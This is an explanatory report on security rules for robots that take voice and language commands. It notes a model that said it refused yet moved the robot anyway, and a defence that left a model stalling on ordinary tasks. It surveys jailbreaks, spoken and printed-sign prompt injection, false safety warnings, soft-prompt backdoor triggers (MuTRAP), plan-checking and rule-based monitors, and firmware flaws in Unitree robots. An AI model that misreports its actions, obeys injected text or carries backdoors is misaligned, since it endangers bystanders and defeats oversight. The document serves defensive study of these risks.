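# Security Rules for Networked Robots That Take Voice and Language Commands

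## How a spoken command reaches a robot's motors, and how robots are approved for sale

A networked robot with a language interface is a machine that moves under its own power, is connected to a local network or the internet, and acts on ordinary sentences. These robots include home humanoids, four-legged inspection robots, wheeled service robots and some factory arms. Most robots still run routines that an engineer wrote in advance. In newer designs, an AI model processes the person's instructions. Some use a language model, which reads and produces text and can turn a request into a plan. Others use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly.

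Safety rules for machines are much older than robots that take language commands, and cybersecurity rules for connected products developed separately. Both now apply to these robots. The difficult part is language input, which is any spoken or written natural language that can change what the robot does, including text it reads through its camera. To determine which rules apply to this input, one has to know which parts of the system process it after the robot receives it.

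### From the microphone to the motors

*Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Toyota service robot, which a student team enters in household-robot competitions, turns a spoken command into actions. A microphone picks up the command, and Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribes it. The software then gives a language model the transcribed command, a description of the robot's role, information about the surroundings and a list of 12 ready-made skills, including moving, finding an object and grasping. The model replies with a sequence of skills. In the team's example of a cup on a desk, the sequence is move, find, grasp. The command "bring me the knife from the kitchen" would need much the same sequence plus a trip back, and little would differ for the skill software except the object's name.

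The transcript records the words but not the voice, so the model isn't told who spoke. Unless a designer adds speaker recognition, a visitor's request looks the same as the owner's from this point on.

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on robots of this kind, represents the planning step as *p* = *G*(*u*, *o*), where *u* is the instruction, *o* is everything the robot has observed so far and *p* is the plan. The instruction and the camera's view are inputs to the same function, so when *G* is a model that can read, any label, screen or notice in the kitchen is part of its input. A policy module then turns the plan and the latest observation into an action, and a motion controller converts the action into motor commands that the joints can physically carry out. The controller takes account of the robot's position and limits but has no information about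 why the arm is moving.

A vision-language-action model merges the planning and policy steps, but commercial designs often put a separate planner above it. Google's current planner, described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), takes in streamed video, audio and text, then hands the movement to a vision-language-action model or to the robot's own navigation software. Developers reach the planner through Google's programming interface. In one demonstration, it had Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, fetch popcorn on a spoken-style request. Google updated the movement side in November 2026 with its most capable vision-language-action model so far, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026).

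The home humanoid NEO, made by 1X, shows a typical split between robot and cloud. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes a language model, running off the robot, that extracts the goal from a spoken conversation. A second program, also off the robot, converts the goal into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Only the vector goes into the action model, which has 160 million parameters, runs on NEO's own processor and produces new movements about five times a second. According to 1X's *Latest AI Updates*, a larger "world model" became the core of the system in January 2026. As 1X's *From Video to Action* explains, this model uses a text prompt and a camera frame to predict a video of the task being done, and a companion model works out the movements that would produce that video.

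Computing power is the main reason for the split. *ECHO* (2026) notes that large models compete with fast motor control for a humanoid's limited onboard computer, so it generates motion in the cloud and leaves a light tracking controller on the robot. In *SENTINEL* (2025), the model runs on a graphics card wired to the robot and takes 16 to 26 milliseconds per inference, while the onboard motor controller runs 200 times a second. Speech understanding and planning are therefore the steps most likely to run on someone else's servers, and balance and joint control are the least likely. But the cloud is optional. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a walking robot whose language model runs entirely on a local machine, partly because the model only has to output two speeds and a turning rate. Google also offers a version of its action model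 for robots with no connection, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

The last component, in robots that have one, is the safety controller, a separate, certified computer or circuit that carries out safety functions whatever the main software does. A safety function is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit near people. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested language models in this role. They gave four models written safety rules for a Unitree G1 humanoid, such as staying at or below 30% of top speed when a person is less than a metre away, and ran 40 sessions of 100 commands with simulated sensor readings. In one logged turn, with a person at 0.6 metres, GPT-4o-mini replied that it was rejecting the command but still moved the robot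 at the requested 50%.

These were small models, and stronger ones exist, but the delay is harder to dismiss. The cloud models took a median of about 4 to 6 seconds per command, and a local one took between 1 and 2, whereas a certified protective stop reacts in milliseconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers six metres in the time a cloud model typically takes to respond. Hansen and Xu report that Google's newer planner does halt a humanoid when a person comes near, which is a useful extra layer, but Bajrami and colleagues conclude that fixed on-board monitors should enforce time-critical limits.

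A fixed monitor can only enforce rules that correspond to sensor readings. A sensor can measure a distance below half a metre, but no sensor reading corresponds to "Do not hand the tool blade-first", one of the examples Bajrami and colleagues give. The safety controller can slow the arm that carries the knife, but only the language model is in a position to judge whether the robot should be carrying a knife to this person.

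### Ways in

Each link in this chain is also a place where somebody else's input can enter.

| Entry point | What comes through it | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound in the room | Speech, from a person or a loudspeaker | To be within earshot, or to control something that is |
| Text in view | Signs, labels, screens | To put text where the camera will see it |
| Bluetooth | Set-up and short-range control | To be nearby, plus a permission or a flaw |
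| Wi-Fi | Commands, video, data between devices | A place on the network, plus a permission or a flaw |
| Phone app | Commands, schedules, remote viewing | The owner's phone or account |
| Maker's cloud | Speech processing, plans, remote operation | Access to the servers or to an account on them |
| Software updates | New code for the whole robot | Control over what the robot accepts as genuine |

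A single robot can receive commands and data by several routes. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, a humanoid on general sale, and mapped 22 software services under one master program. Voice and chat services run continuously. Others handle Bluetooth, updates, and a video and data link to the phone app. The update and status services hold connections open to outside servers. 1X's NEO has a voice interface and an app, and 1X also offers a scheduled mode in which an employee remotely supervises the robot through chores it has not learned.

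### The intruder and the wrong speaker

Unlike the other five rows of the table, the first two describe attacks that give someone control of the robot's computer, either over Bluetooth or through the cloud. The attacker can then bypass the language model, send commands straight to the motion software and watch through the cameras. This difference matters for nearly every rule discussed later. The defences are those used on other computers: passwords, encryption, signed updates and prompt repair of known flaws.

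A guest who says "bring me the knife" can misuse a robot without breaking into it. The microphone, transcription and planner all work as designed, but the robot obeys someone whose command it should have ignored. Logs will show no forged password, and there is no faulty code for an update to fix. The same is true of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in what an AI model hears or reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by how much they know about the system, and describes the person with no inside knowledge, who can only speak or type to the robot, as the most common and practical case. The paper also rates this attacker's position as weaker, because they have to work by trial and error. A speaker is also limited to the robot's existing skills, whereas an intruder may be able to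 add new ones.

Some failures begin with a conventional break-in but cause harm through the model. Gong and colleagues mention a compromised cloud service that alters the information a model receives, so that the model acts on false input. A model can also misunderstand a command without any attack. *Immersive Social Interaction with VR and LLM-Assisted Humanoids* (2026) reports that GPT-4 sometimes misinterpreted spoken commands to a humanoid robot, so the developers had the system ask for confirmation when the model was unsure. This is a sensible way to catch misheard commands, but it does little to stop an unauthorized speaker, who will confirm the command.

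### What a failure rate measures

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that makes safety functions reliable to a stated degree. For machinery, that degree is usually a performance level from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest), defined in the standard ISO 13849. Each level is a range of probabilities of dangerous failure per hour. According to IDEC, a maker of safety switches, the probability at level *a* is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for each hour of operation. At level *d*, which is common for industrial robots, it is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million.

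Here is what such a number means in use. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two product managers at an automation company about the then draft standard for industrial robots, gives one acceptable value as a dangerous failure probability below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Take a robot right at that limit that runs 2,000 hours a year:

4.43 × 10⁻⁷ × 2,000 ≈ 0.00089 dangerous failures a year

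That is one dangerous failure in roughly 1,100 years of use, or about nine a year in a fleet of 10,000 such robots. A failure is dangerous if the stop or speed limit would not work when somebody needed it, for example because a relay had stuck. For an injury to happen, somebody would also have to be in the way.

The arithmetic works because parts wear out more or less independently and at a steady rate. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a guidance document on these calculations, lists the constant rate among the assumptions that users must check for themselves. The calculation leaves out systematic failures, which include design errors and software faults, as exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* confirms. Under the definitions discussed in Morgan's *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018), a failure is systematic when it is "related in a deterministic way to a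 certain cause" and only a change to the design or procedures can remove it. Engineers control such faults through reviews, testing and disciplined development.

Attacks don't fit well into either half of the scheme. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* says deliberate failures are a matter for cybersecurity specialists. A forecast of nine failures a year across a fleet is meaningful for relays, but for a flaw that every robot of one model shares, the forecast might be zero until somebody finds the flaw and 10,000 the week after.

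A model's misreading of a sentence is closer to a design fault, but nobody can list in advance the sentences that will trigger it. In the benchmark by Bajrami and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini broke the safety rules 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 times across five identical sessions, so the mean of 3.8 describes none of them. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a robot arm on which the spoken Korean word for "stop" triggers the emergency stop, with speech recognition that is 94% accurate. Converting that rate per command into the rate per hour needed for a performance level would require knowing how often people shout "stop", in what noise and in what accent. A performance level assumes these conditions are already known.

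Phoenix Contact, a supplier of industrial controls, points out that the current editions of the two main machinery standards on functional safety, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, address how cybersecurity affects safety functions. However, the failure rate itself has no term for an intruder or for the wrong person giving a command.

### Standards, laws and permission to sell

A law binds everyone who sells in its territory, and authorities can enforce it with fines or by ordering products off the market. A standard is a technical document written by a committee of experts and published by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following it is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it.

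Standards take years to develop, and how far a reader can rely on a document depends on the stage it has reached. A working draft circulates among the experts writing it and can change completely. A committee draft goes to the national standards bodies on the responsible committee for comment. All of ISO's national members may then vote on an enquiry draft. If the committee needs a final draft, members vote yes or no on it, with the technical content essentially fixed, before the standard is published. For industrial robots, KEBA's interviewees explain, the national groups that contribute to this process include manufacturers, users and accident insurers. The interviewees advised robot makers to start work at the final draft, since developing and certifying a safety system can take several years. A published document may contain no requirements. For example, one listing shows the guidance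 on failure-rate calculation as a draft, while iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) shows it as a published technical report, a type of document that provides information but isn't binding.

In the European Union, the maker of a robot must show that it meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. The maker analyses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. No authority inspects most machines beforehand, but for some higher-risk products an independent body must first examine the design or the maker's quality system. The United States has no general pre-sale approval for the mechanical safety of consumer robots, although a robot's radio needs authorisation from the communications regulator.

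European law links the two kinds of document through harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a maker follows one, the product is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A maker can show compliance in other ways, but must then prove it without that presumption. The presumption covers only what the standard covers. If a harmonised standard specifies how fast an emergency stop must act but has no rule on who may give a spoken order, a robot built to it is presumed to comply on the stop but not on the order, even where the law covers both.

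## Experiments on robots that obey speech, text and signs

Researchers have tried to measure how easily the wrong person's words can move a robot, which matters a great deal if a standard has no rule on who may give spoken orders. In these experiments, the attacker breaks no password and, with one exception, only speaks, types or puts something in front of a camera.

Attacks on voice-controlled devices predate robots with language models. In 2017, researchers sent voice assistants commands at frequencies too high for people to hear. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) reports that this attack and a later variant succeeded more than 95% of the time in controlled conditions. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, a program called RoboPAIR jailbroke all three systems its developers tried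 in 2024, meaning it got around the models' safety training. The systems were a Unitree Go2 robot dog, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a driving simulator. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes the same pattern in newer tests, in which robots refused openly harmful orders but carried out disguised ones. It gives no figures for these tests.

Jailbreak success is harder to define for a robot than for a chatbot, because the model has to produce a plan that the robot can carry out, not just forbidden text. Huang and colleagues note that many standard jailbreaks fail because the plan calls functions that the robot doesn't have. A model can also refuse in words and still issue the harmful plan, as happened in the BadRobot experiments that they summarise and with GPT-4o-mini in the benchmark by Bajrami and colleagues. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether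 the researchers counted words, plans or movements.

### False warnings

An attacker may want the robot to stop rather than hurt someone. Steinberg and Gal use the term "semantic denial of service" for attacks in which the robot halts because it detects what looks like a safety warning, although nothing is wrong.

They tested it on a simulated home robot with tasks such as fetching a baby's bottle or taking someone a walking frame. At each decision point, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, the current task and a transcript of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions from a set modelled on the Unitree Go2. The researchers added one of 15 short safety phrases to the transcript. Eight were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and seven were reports of a hazard. All used ordinary language and were not tuned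 to any model. The researchers played no sound and moved no robot, so the results cover only the model's decision.

When the models were instructed to trust the audio, the five most effective false warnings stopped Gemini-3-Flash in 71% of trials, GPT-5-Nano in 70%, InternVL3.5-38B in 45% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 84%. Without a false warning, the four models stopped for no reason less than 0.5% of the time.

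Repeating a warning added little and sometimes made it less effective, but adding a different warning helped much more. Qwen3-VL stopped in 70% of trials after one phrase, 46% after the same phrase twice and 90% after two different ones. With three different phrases, Gemini-3-Flash stopped 98% of the time. Steinberg and Gal hypothesize that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence for the same emergency, which is consistent with the models' written reasoning. Safety engineers deliberately use the same principle, because two sensors that agree are more believable than one. In this case, however, both warnings could come from the same loudspeaker, and the model cannot tell from a transcript whether they do.

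The camera gave some protection, since false reports of hazards it would have shown rarely stopped the models. A reported spill on the floor did so about 2% of the time, compared with about 11% for a reported fault inside the robot. (These rates are averages over all models and all instructions, including the defensive ones discussed below, which is why they are so much lower.) The models did not learn to ignore false alarms during a conversation. Over four turns, while they were still instructed to trust the audio, the share of false warnings that stopped them ranged from 24% for GPT-5-Nano to 87% for Qwen3-VL. Models from Chinese developers responded most to Chinese phrases and the other two to English ones, so a manufacturer that tests in only one language could badly underestimate the problem.

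In Qwen3-VL at least, this behaviour seems to come from following instructions in general, rather than from safety training making the model too cautious. Steinberg and Gal tested a version whose safety training had been removed, and it stopped in 14.5% of trials, against 13.8% for the original. The ability to follow instructions is also what makes a language-controlled robot useful.

### Speech and print on real machines

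The closest thing to a test on a commercial robot took place at Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that a team called BT6 got a Unitree Go2 to behave aggressively using only its standard camera and microphone. The planning models were Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. In the speech test, the team compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after someone spoke near it. In a camera test, the robot scanned a printed code containing an instruction to run at a person, and its behaviour changed noticeably.

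BT6 sorted the failures into three classes. In the first, the robot moved in a way that went against its task or its safety requirements. In the second, it took commands from the attacker's words instead of from the operator. In the third, it ignored, delayed or reinterpreted later commands because of what it had heard earlier. The third class is the most worrying for anyone who plans to rely on a spoken "stop", because the robot could ignore, delay or reinterpret that command too.

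Limiting a speaker to the Go2's existing skills may not restrict them much. BT6 examined the firmware and found a skill whose name refers to attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. They concluded that some combinations of assigned roles could also disable object detection.

Antipov gives no number of trials or success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work on this robot but not how often. The models came from Google, and the voice assistant that Unitree ships might do better or worse. In CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a hackers' congress, the speakers jailbroke a related assistant, the language agent on a Unitree humanoid, with one spoken or typed sentence as the first step of a conventional break-in.

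The data on printed signs is better. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used software to search for signs whose wording and appearance would lead a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to a wrong decision. The attacker knew the model's task and standing instructions but had no access to the model's internals. The study tested two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to decide whether to brake for pedestrians, and a second drone had to identify a particular police car.

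| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Braking for pedestrians | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The figures show how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images that the search software had not used. InternVL2.5 made the dangerous driving decision a third of the time even without the attacker's sign, so the sign accounts for only 18 of its 51 percentage points. The sign accounts for nearly all of GPT-4o's rate.

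Burbano and colleagues then placed printed signs in front of a robotic vehicle with a forward camera, and the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes the work as the first academic study of such attacks on AI systems with bodies. None of the test systems was a household robot, but a home robot with a planner that can read text has the same weakness.

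Not every sign works. In two of the researchers' own examples, the car still stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go. The second sign worked after they changed its colours but not its wording. A manufacturer therefore learns very little from trying a few signs and seeing no effect. Burbano and colleagues also found that signs carried over to new images better on GPT-4o than on InternVL2.5, which they attribute to GPT-4o's better reading ability. If they're right, newer models could be more exposed to this attack because they read even better.

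VicOne, a Taiwanese company that sells security for cars and robots, demonstrated a simpler version at the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, VicOne's researchers had trained a vision-language-action model for a robot dog. The dog raised its paws to fight when it saw a picture of a boxer and made a heart shape when it saw a smiling woman. When the researchers placed a conference flyer with some combative words in large type in front of the woman's picture, the dog punched instead. This was a vendor's demonstration with no published trial count, on a model the vendor itself had just trained to throw punches. Still, it suggests that written words can outweigh a picture even in a model with no separate planner.

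### A hidden word in the planner

In the exception mentioned at the start, language only triggers the attack. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) plant secret trigger words in a robot's planner before anybody uses it. The work comes from Binghamton University, and IROS, one of the main robotics conferences, accepted it for 2026.

It takes advantage of a common way to adapt one large model to many robots. The model, *F*, stays unchanged on a server. Each robot has a "soft prompt", *P*, a small set of numbers tuned for its job, which it sends along with the request, *x*. The plan is then

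*y* = *F*(*P*, *x*)

An attacker who supplies the training data for *P*, or has access to the tuning process, can tune it to give a normal plan for a normal request and a harmful plan whenever *x* contains a trigger word. The server's model is clean, so inspecting it would reveal nothing.

Al Nahian and colleagues tried this on seven models, from GPT-2 Large to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with two trigger words in each. They counted an attack as successful only if the plan contained every harmful step. Success rates ran from 97.3% to 100%, and at least 99.4% of plans for ordinary requests stayed harmless. With 20 trigger words in one planner, the least reliable trigger worked 98.1% of the time, and unrelated words set off the harmful plan in at most 1.6% of cases. Multiple triggers are a problem for existing detection methods, which mostly look for one word with a suspiciously strong effect.

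The researchers ran plans for six household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator, with about 65 to 128 samples per task. Average completion rates were slightly higher after the attack on all five models they compared, but success rates on individual tasks sometimes changed a lot. On one DeepSeek model, the success rate for petting the cat fell from 74% to 37%, while the rate for relaxing on the sofa rose from 54% to 84%. An owner might find such a robot erratic but would have no reason to suspect a hidden trigger.

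They also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm mounted on a wheeled base, using a toy knife and a toy hand, to prove that a robot could physically carry out such a plan. They don't report how many times they ran it. The models are old and small by current standards, but the attack depends less on the model's intelligence than on who had access to the tuning data. The obvious protection is therefore to control suppliers and check that nobody has altered the files. These are ordinary cybersecurity measures, unlike the defence against a stranger's voice.

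### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest defence is to add a sentence or two to the model's standing instructions. Steinberg and Gal compared six such defences with the baseline instruction to trust the audio. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of trials in which the model stopped. The second also includes trials with any other disruption, such as calling a human for no reason or acknowledging the warning instead of getting on with the task. Both numbers are for the five most effective phrases.

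| Instruction | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio | 71 / 77 | 70 / 70 | 45 / 45 | 84 / 96 |
| Act only on registered voices | 39 / 44 | 41 / 75 | 57 / 59 | 94 / 100 |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 13 / 31 | 10 / 11 | 71 / 71 | 28 / 86 |
| Be cautious but never stop fully | 12 / 53 | 8 / 25 | 32 / 34 | 45 / 100 |
| Reason through four checks first | 12 / 21 | 14 / 14 | 34 / 34 | 28 / 100 |
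| Require three warnings in five seconds | 0 / 39 | 0 / 5 | 30 / 32 | 6 / 87 |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 5 / 5 | 2 / 27 | 30 / 34 | 10 / 98 |

Several of these reduce stops, but the robot can still fail to finish its task. Telling the model to distrust all audio cut the average stop rate across the four models from 68% to 12%. Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it announced that it had heard the warning and would not act on it. A robot that does this at every step never finishes fetching the bottle.

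Qwen3-VL also stalled when there was no false warning, so the attack doesn't explain all of its stalling. Steinberg and Gal report the rate without a warning inconsistently, as 5% to 25% of trials in one passage and 10% to 60% in another. They attribute about 32 of the 98 percentage points to the attack. The results for the other models are easier to interpret because their behaviour without an attack was steadier.

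The instruction to distrust audio does more harm in real emergencies. Under it, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. This makes sense because a true warning and a false one can use the same words. According to Steinberg and Gal, every instruction that reduced the attack's success also reduced the response to real hazards. That is a bad compromise for a home robot, because attackers with loudspeakers are rare and the microphone is there to hear people like a parent shouting because a child is behind the robot.

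### Checking who is speaking

Since the words are the same, the difference must come from something else, most naturally the speaker. The "registered voices" row in the table does not test this idea, because the models received only transcripts and had no voices to check. Averaged over the four models, the stop rate fell only from 68% to 58%.

In another part of the experiment, Steinberg and Gal simulated a robot in which an earlier component, such as voice recognition, labelled each line of the transcript as coming from the verified operator or an unknown speaker. They compared it with a robot that had no labels, and with one whose operator typed commands on a separate channel while the microphone picked up only the room.

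| Model | No labels | Speaker labels | Operator types separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 12.2% | 14.0% | 3.0% |

These are stop rates averaged over all 15 phrases and all seven instructions. Labels helped InternVL3.5 a lot and the other three models not at all. So even a perfect voice recogniser may be of little use if it only adds a note for the language model to consider. The recogniser would have to act on its result, for instance by blocking an unknown speaker's orders before they reach the model. That brings back the earlier dilemma in a milder form, because a visitor's shout of alarm should still get through. A sensible design might let anyone stop the robot but only registered people start it, though this would leave denial of service unsolved.

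The separate channel lowered the stop rate for every model, but the cause of the drop is less certain. In their set-up, Steinberg and Gal describe the false warning as arriving through the microphone in all three cases, but they later discuss the third case as if it had arrived in the operator's typed message. Either way, they recommend checking voices before the transcript reaches the model. They did not test a working voice check, which they name as future work.

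### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A second group of defences checks what the robot is about to do, regardless of where the instruction came from. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge the robot's plan. Some of the same researchers built MuTRAP.

A harmful plan can be hard to detect because each step may look harmless on its own. In one example, a robot asked to serve coffee throws away a box that contains somebody's medicine. The danger is apparent only to someone who keeps track of what is in the box. PROTEA therefore removes objects that play no part in the plan, then checks the actions one at a time. A judge model classifies each action as malicious or not. If the action is malicious, the robot halts. Otherwise, another model call predicts how the action would change the room and stores the result for the next step.

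The researchers took 750 ordinary household plans from VirtualHome and inserted harmful behaviour from a set of 91 examples they had written by hand. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared the recall and precision of PROTEA with those of a simple version in which the judge reads the whole plan once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flags. If the robot always obeys the judge, the number of harmful plans carried out falls by the same share. Precision is the share of flagged plans that are actually harmful.

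| Judge | One reading: recall | One reading: precision | Step by step: recall | Step by step: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these three models, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than a single reading did and raised many more false alarms. For example, the judges objected to a robot walking towards a bin, or turning on a light after a different one had gone off. Altaweel and colleagues still recommend either method for models of this type, although the single reading did better in their own tests. Three other models did badly in a single reading, with Llama 3.3 70B catching 79% of harmful plans, Mixtral 8x22B 53% and Phi-4 51%. PROTEA's step-by-step method raised those shares considerably. The loss of important items, such as keys or a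 phone, remained the hardest type of harm for every model to detect.

Precision also flatters a judge when the test contains many harmful plans. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that half of the test plans were harmful. The share of *harmless* plans that set off an alarm is then

recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

GPT-OSS-120B raises false alarms on about 3% of harmless requests with one reading and 28% when it works step by step. A household that makes 20 harmless requests a day would get a false alarm roughly every day and a half with the first method. With the second it would get between five and six a day, and few people would leave the system switched on.

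PROTEA also adds delay. It makes two model calls for every action it approves, so a ten-step plan takes 20 calls. Bajrami and colleagues measured four to six seconds per command for cloud models. At that speed, checking the plan would take between one and two minutes, though a faster model would shorten that.

Altaweel and colleagues did use a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base, but only to demonstrate the danger, not to measure the defence. It carried out a harmful plan and put a medicine container in the bin. For the test of PROTEA, they inserted harmful plans by hand instead of using plans from a planner infected with MuTRAP. The method also assumes an accurate list of the objects in the room and a judge that nobody has tampered with. A simulator supplies the list automatically, but in a real kitchen it would have to come from the robot's camera, which the sign experiments showed attackers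 can exploit.

### Formal rules and separate monitors

Other researchers would rather not have one language model check another. They turn safety rules into formal logic, which a conventional program can check with a definite yes or no. The usual notation is temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The rule that the stove must never be on while there is paper on it becomes

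**always** not (*stove on* and *paper on stove*)

The program then checks the plan step by step and rejects it if the forbidden combination occurs. RoboGuard, one of the systems Altaweel and colleagues describe, does this by first relating general safety rules to the objects around the robot, then removing unsafe plans. Safety Chip similarly enforces logical constraints on a robot's language model.

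Altaweel and colleagues object that someone who knows the setting has to write the rules carefully, and that rules for one setting often don't fit another. This is a fair point about homes, where no one will think to write a rule about medicine in a cardboard box. But the team has a competing method, PROTEA, and their experiment compares it only with simpler versions of itself. The experiment reports no figures for how much rule-based systems reduce unsafe actions or how often they raise false alarms, so it can't show which approach is better. They also cite an earlier study, POEX, which found that existing defences often miss harmful plans or raise too many false alarms.

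The most conservative option is a monitor that does not process language. Barez wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, together with a physical emergency brake, so that safety doesn't depend on the AI being right. A safety controller does a similar job. Judging by the experiments above, a limit on speed and distance should catch a robot dog that runs at somebody, provided that no spoken command can switch the limit off. It would not stop a robot arm from putting medicine in the bin, because the arm moves slowly and nobody is near it. It also would not help against false warnings that make a robot stop, because a safety controller treats a stopped robot as safe. Plan checkers have the same problem, because they accept "stop" as a plan.

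### How much a few trials can prove

Many of these results rest on few trials, and some on a single staged run. Steinberg and Gal report Wilson intervals, a standard way to calculate which true rates are compatible with a small sample. If an attack works in all *n* trials, the lower end of the 95% interval is

*n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

One success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 21%, and ten successes in ten trials with a rate as low as 72%. These figures assume that the trials were typical, but people who demonstrate attacks on stage choose ones that work. The uncertainty hardly matters for an attack, because a robot dog that attacks one bystander in five is as unacceptable as one that attacks four in five, and a single honest demonstration is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

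It is much harder to show that a defence works than to show that an attack does. If a defence lets through no unsafe actions in 20 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,800 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested. An attacker can look for another kind, as Burbano and colleagues did when they changed a sign's colours. Such trials are far from demonstrating the low failure rates that functional safety requires.

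Most of the models are also out of date. The sign experiments used GPT-4o, and the planners with hidden triggers were smaller and older. Newer models may resist better, but it isn't safe to assume so, because size alone did not predict which judges caught harmful plans, and models that read better may be more vulnerable to signs. The Black Hat demonstration, which included a planning model from 2026, is the best evidence that the problem persists, but it is the only experiment here without figures. Gong and colleagues reviewed 96 studies of robots run by large AI models and also found gaps in how researchers evaluate attacks and defences.

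For anyone writing a safety standard, the most important missing measurement is how often a certified safety controller, working as designed, would intervene before someone got hurt, and how often it would let the robot continue because every speed and distance was within limits. Steinberg and Gal recorded decisions without moving anything, and the Binghamton team staged its knife attack with toys, so neither experiment measured this.

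## Security flaws found in robots already on sale

In the experiments with speech and signs, the attackers almost always left the robot's software unchanged. Researchers who examine robots on sale mostly find more familiar problems, such as missing passwords and encryption keys that every unit shares. Many of these flaws give an outsider "root" access, or full administrative control of the robot's computer. A disclosed flaw usually gets a CVE, a public identifier that lets makers, owners and authorities refer to the same problem.

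Much of this research concerns the Chinese company Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid and the Go2 robot dog. Researchers study its robots partly because they can afford them, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). A long list of Unitree flaws is therefore weak evidence that its competitors' robots are safer.

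### The G1's shared keys and outgoing data

Mayoral-Vilches published the teardown of the G1 in September 2025 along with a shorter paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), written with two independent researchers. The three found that the robot encrypts its configuration files in two layers. They broke the outer layer completely and the inner one in part. The outer key was the same on all the G1s they compared, so anyone who extracts it from one robot can remove that layer on the others.

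They still call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, which would mean the others have even weaker security. In their comparison with the rest of the industry, they also credit the G1 with having no built-in secret keys, which contradicts their own finding.

The G1 also connects to two outside servers within five seconds of starting up. In the ten minutes of traffic the researchers recorded, the robot sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes without notifying the owner. Each report contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the temperature and torque of each joint, and a list of its software services.

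It is less clear whether the G1 also sends sound and pictures. The summary of Mayoral-Vilches's full report lists audio and visual data among what leaves the robot, but according to the shorter paper, a limited inspection of the traffic could not confirm this. The reports sent every five minutes can't hold much sound, since 4.6 kilobytes is less than five seconds of heavily compressed phone speech. But the same paper gives the traffic on one connection as about one megabit per second, which is roughly 8,000 times what the reports need and enough for video. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and settling it would require inspecting a longer recording of the traffic. The answer matters outside the field because a US decision on robot imports cites such risks.

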